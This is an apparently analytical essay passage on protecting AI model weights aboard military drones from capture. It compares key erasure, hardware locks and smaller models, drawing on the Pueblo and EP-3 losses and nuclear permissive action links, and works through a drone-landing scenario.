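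The intent of whoever is handling the equipment matters less when the signs of capture come late. If someone opens the case of a drone behind enemy lines, erasing the model is right even if that person is a curious farmer, because the owner has probably lost the drone anyway. Machines are therefore best suited to acting on late signs, such as an opened case. Early signs are more ambiguous, so a person should interpret them when one is available.

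### Designing for loss

In February 1969, the Pentagon's research office asked whether the NSA would speed up its development of cipher equipment because of the loss of Pueblo. Howard Barlow, who ran the agency's communications security work, replied that the agency had already planned for the enemy to capture tactical equipment occasionally. According to NSA's history of the affair, he said that changing the settings daily kept messages secure, so the basic machines did not need emergency replacement. The agency's director, General Marshall Carter, told Congress the same thing the following month, adding that no setting stayed in use for more than 24 hours.

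This approach makes the timing of destruction much less important, because if the crew fails to destroy a key, the owner can replace it and keep using the same type of machine.

The captor still learns something from the machine. Carter admitted that the designs could help communist cryptologists predict future American equipment and improve their own. The approach also fails if the enemy has another source of keys, as the Soviet Union did through the Walker ring.

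American signals intelligence had no equivalent, only a "no compromise" rule that relied on crews to protect or destroy everything. The U.S. Navy and NSA team that investigated the EP-3 blamed much of the damage on this difference and recommended designing signals-intelligence equipment so that a captor could not exploit it. The team found no single method that would work for everything, but it thought encrypting laptops was promising.

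Designing for loss doesn't remove the need to decide, because someone still has to erase the current key, but it can make that decision much easier to carry out. The EP-3's squadron owned small electronic devices that could hold many keys and erase them quickly, but the crew had left these behind and brought keys on paper tape, which they had to tear up by hand.

### Why model weights are harder to write off

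After a device carrying an AI model is captured, the owner can change the passwords and keys that its other devices use and stop sending updates to the captured one. But as Oesch and colleagues point out, neither step recalls weights that someone has already extracted.

| | Captured cipher key | Captured model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the captor can do | Read messages protected by that key | Run the model, study it and look for ways to fool it |
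| What the owner can do | Issue a new key, often within hours | Train a different model, which may take weeks or months |
| What the captor keeps afterwards | Messages it has already recorded | A working copy of the model |

Some of the information a drone carries soon loses its value, such as a list of this week's targets or pictures of terrain that shelling has changed. The ability to recognise a tank stays useful much longer.

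Oesch and colleagues advise defenders to assume that a determined attacker will extract something from a captured device, and to limit its value. One method ties the model to its hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review, describes a system called CoreGuard that rearranges a model's weights so that a stolen copy doesn't work without authorisation. But researchers recovered key information from one earlier design by studying the locked model's weights and its answers to queries, without reading the key itself. Such a lock also doesn't stop a captor from keeping the device and using the model on it.

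Another method is to give each device a somewhat different model, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the others. Nobody has yet shown how well this protects a fleet, and the owner has to train, test and update many models instead of one.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. This would close the gap left by security chips that protect only the key and leave the weights in ordinary memory. The module is still a proposal, and according to the agenda, current secure processors were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. The module would also be harder to fit into a cheap drone than into a data centre.

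Designing for loss therefore only partly works for AI models. It can make the weights harder to extract and less useful if stolen, but it can't make them expire overnight like a cipher key.

### Carrying less

The simplest way to reduce the harm from capture is to carry a less valuable model. After Pueblo, the NSA told the Pentagon that it was reviewing the documents all its mobile units carried, to limit them to what each mission absolutely required. Yet in 2001, some of the software on the EP-3 still included its source code, which the crew didn't need. A drone likewise has no use for training data or development tools, and one that only has to recognise vehicles doesn't need a model that can also plan an attack.

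A small model trained to find one type of radar may reveal more about its owner's plans than a much larger general model that anyone can download. If the owner builds on a published model, only the additions are secret. Oesch and colleagues recommend deciding what to protect by asking what is secret and what the attacker already knows.

Carrying a smaller, less sensitive model also makes false alarms rarer. If its capture would be five times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, the probability of capture that justifies erasing it rises from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so the device can wait for better evidence.

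But a smaller model may perform worse on every flight. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 devices flies 250,000 missions a year, and the smaller model fails on one extra mission in 100. At $1,000 a mission, that costs $2.5 million a year. If the fleet loses five intact models a year, the smaller model is worthwhile when it reduces the harm from each loss by more than $500,000. If automatic erasure already prevents 99 percent of those losses, the reduction must exceed $50 million per remaining loss. Reliable erasure therefore weakens the case for carrying a smaller model.

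### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice when it stationed nuclear weapons in Europe. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired weapons engineer, describes the initial plan for emergency destruction, in which troops would blow up the weapons in place just before the enemy overran the site. Someone therefore had to judge when the site was about to fall, and a false alarm would have been terrible. Stevens watched troops rehearse at sites in Europe and was impressed by their efficiency, but on reflection was astonished by how much damage they would do to the surroundings if they really destroyed the weapons en masse.

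In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to support NATO. A weapon with such a lock can't be armed without the right code, so a thief can't use it even if its guards never make a decision. In the same order, Kennedy told the weapons laboratories to develop ways for a weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

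Later weapons combine several of these protections, though not every weapon has all of them:

- **Limited tries.** The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists locks that stop accepting codes after a limited number of attempts. One type stays locked until someone resets it.
- **Command disablement.** A person can deliberately make the warhead inoperable without blowing it up. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, says that this always requires a human to start it.
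- **Active protection.** Sensors detect an attempt to reach critical parts, and the weapon automatically damages or destroys those parts.
- **Separate storage.** The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) adds that crews may remove critical components and store them elsewhere until they receive an order authorising use.

The most drastic automatic response is triggered by some of the strongest evidence, an attempt to get at the weapon's critical parts. Mistakes with the coded lock are much less serious because authorised staff can reverse them. But someone has to manage the codes, and Sandia Lab News describes a system for locking, unlocking and recoding the weapons that took several years of full-scale engineering to deliver.

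The laboratories also learned not to trust a lock just because one group of experts had failed to open it. An early coded switch was noisy, and designers worried that the sound might reveal its code. An NSA facility tried for about two weeks to pick it and failed, according to Stevens, but John Kane, an engineer in the division that had produced the switch, then found a way to do it.

The nuclear precedent only partly fits drones, because a nuclear weapon can stay locked for years, whereas a drone needs its model throughout the flight. Delay is also less useful for a drone. Stevens defines command disablement as making parts of a weapon inoperable for a limited time against a particular threat. That delay is valuable because American forces will be trying to recapture the weapon. There may be no one trying to recover a drone from enemy territory, so a lock that holds for a day would only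 postpone the copying of its model.

### Locking first and erasing later

An AI device could use the same combination of reversible and permanent measures. To lock itself, the device would clear the running copy of the model from working memory, and its security chip would release the storage key only after receiving a valid code. A recovery team could enter the code and restart the model within minutes. Permanent erasure would still require destroying the key, and the owner would then have to reload the model.

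A device can lock itself on weaker evidence of capture than erasure requires, because a mistaken lock does little harm. But a locked device still holds its key, which a captor with a good laboratory might eventually extract from the chip. The device should therefore switch to erasure when the evidence gets stronger, for example when someone opens the case.

Repeated wrong codes are another possible trigger for erasure. If the code has six digits and the chip destroys the key after ten wrong attempts, a captor who guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in. The chip should count only codes entered through a connector on the device, because otherwise an enemy could erase a whole fleet by broadcasting wrong ones.

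The enemy may also capture a recovery team along with its list of unlock codes. If each code works on one drone for one day, the list soon becomes useless. The owner can replace an unlock code as easily as a cipher key, even though it can't replace the model weights the code protects in the same way.

A person can also choose before the mission how readily the device should lock or erase itself. For a training flight at home, the operator might allow the device only to lock. For a flight near the front, the operator could set it to erase its model if someone opens the case. The person then makes the judgement while there is still time and a working link, and the machine carries out the fast response.

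The person may misjudge the risk or forget to change the setting. An operator who believed a rating like Pueblo's "minimal risk" would choose the weakest protection. It would be safer to arm the device by default whenever it leaves its depot, and to require a deliberate step to relax the setting.

### A drone lands in disputed territory

Suppose a reconnaissance drone loses its link while flying home. Ten minutes later a fault forces it to land in a field between the two armies, too softly to set off a crash sensor. Someone finds it, opens it and tries to copy the model. Oesch and colleagues say owners should define what a disconnected device may keep doing, but they give no timings, so the ten minutes here are only illustrative.

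| Minute | Operator decides | Erase after five minutes without a link | Erase when the case opens | Lock first, erase later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the link fails | The operator can't send a command | The drone starts a timer | The drone flies on | The drone flies on |
| 5: still in the air | No change | The drone erases its model and flies on with a basic program | The drone flies on | The drone flies on |
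| 10: it lands in the field | The model keeps running | Already erased | The model keeps running | The drone clears the running copy and locks |
| 25: someone picks it up | The model keeps running | Already erased | The model keeps running | The drone stays locked and waits for a code |
| 40: someone opens the case | The model keeps running | Already erased | The drone erases its key and running copy | The drone erases its key |
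| 45: someone connects to the memory | The model can be copied | Nothing readable is left | Nothing readable is left | Nothing readable is left |

A drone designed with loss in mind would carry a smaller model and no erasure system, so it would do nothing at any of these times. The finder could copy the model at minute 45, but would get less from it.

If an enemy engineer finds the drone, relying on the operator is the worst choice, because the engineer can copy the full model. The five-minute rule protects the model best, since the drone has nothing readable aboard when it lands. Erasing when the case opens should also work, but the model first runs in the field for half an hour, and an engineer might copy it through an external connector without opening the case. Locking at minute 10 removes the running copy, so the engineer would have to defeat the security chip.

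If a friendly patrol is the finder, the operator's drone still has its model. So does the drone that erases when its case is opened, as long as the patrol leaves the case shut. The patrol can use the locked drone's model again after entering a code at minute 25. The five-minute rule has already erased the model on the remaining drone, so the owner has to reload it.

Counting flights that end safely makes the five-minute rule look much worse. Suppose that for every drone that lands in a field, 50 others lose their link and get home. The rule would erase all 51 models, so 50 drones would finish their flights without the model they were sent out to use. Locking after landing would not affect those 50 if each drone recognised its own base and stayed unlocked there.

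Locking first and erasing later therefore seems the best choice for this drone, although it needs the most equipment and someone has to give the patrol codes. The drone also needs a rule for when no friendly patrol comes. It could erase its key three hours after landing, before its battery runs down, because by then one is less likely to arrive and the key is still at risk.

Other devices need different settings. A one-way attack drone that fails to explode has no recovery team, so it should erase its key as soon as it comes down rather than lock and wait for a code. If a delivery truck breaks down on its own side of the front, a mechanic is much more likely to reach it than an enemy. It should therefore lock when someone opens the case and erase its key only if there is other evidence of capture, such as a recorded position across the front line.
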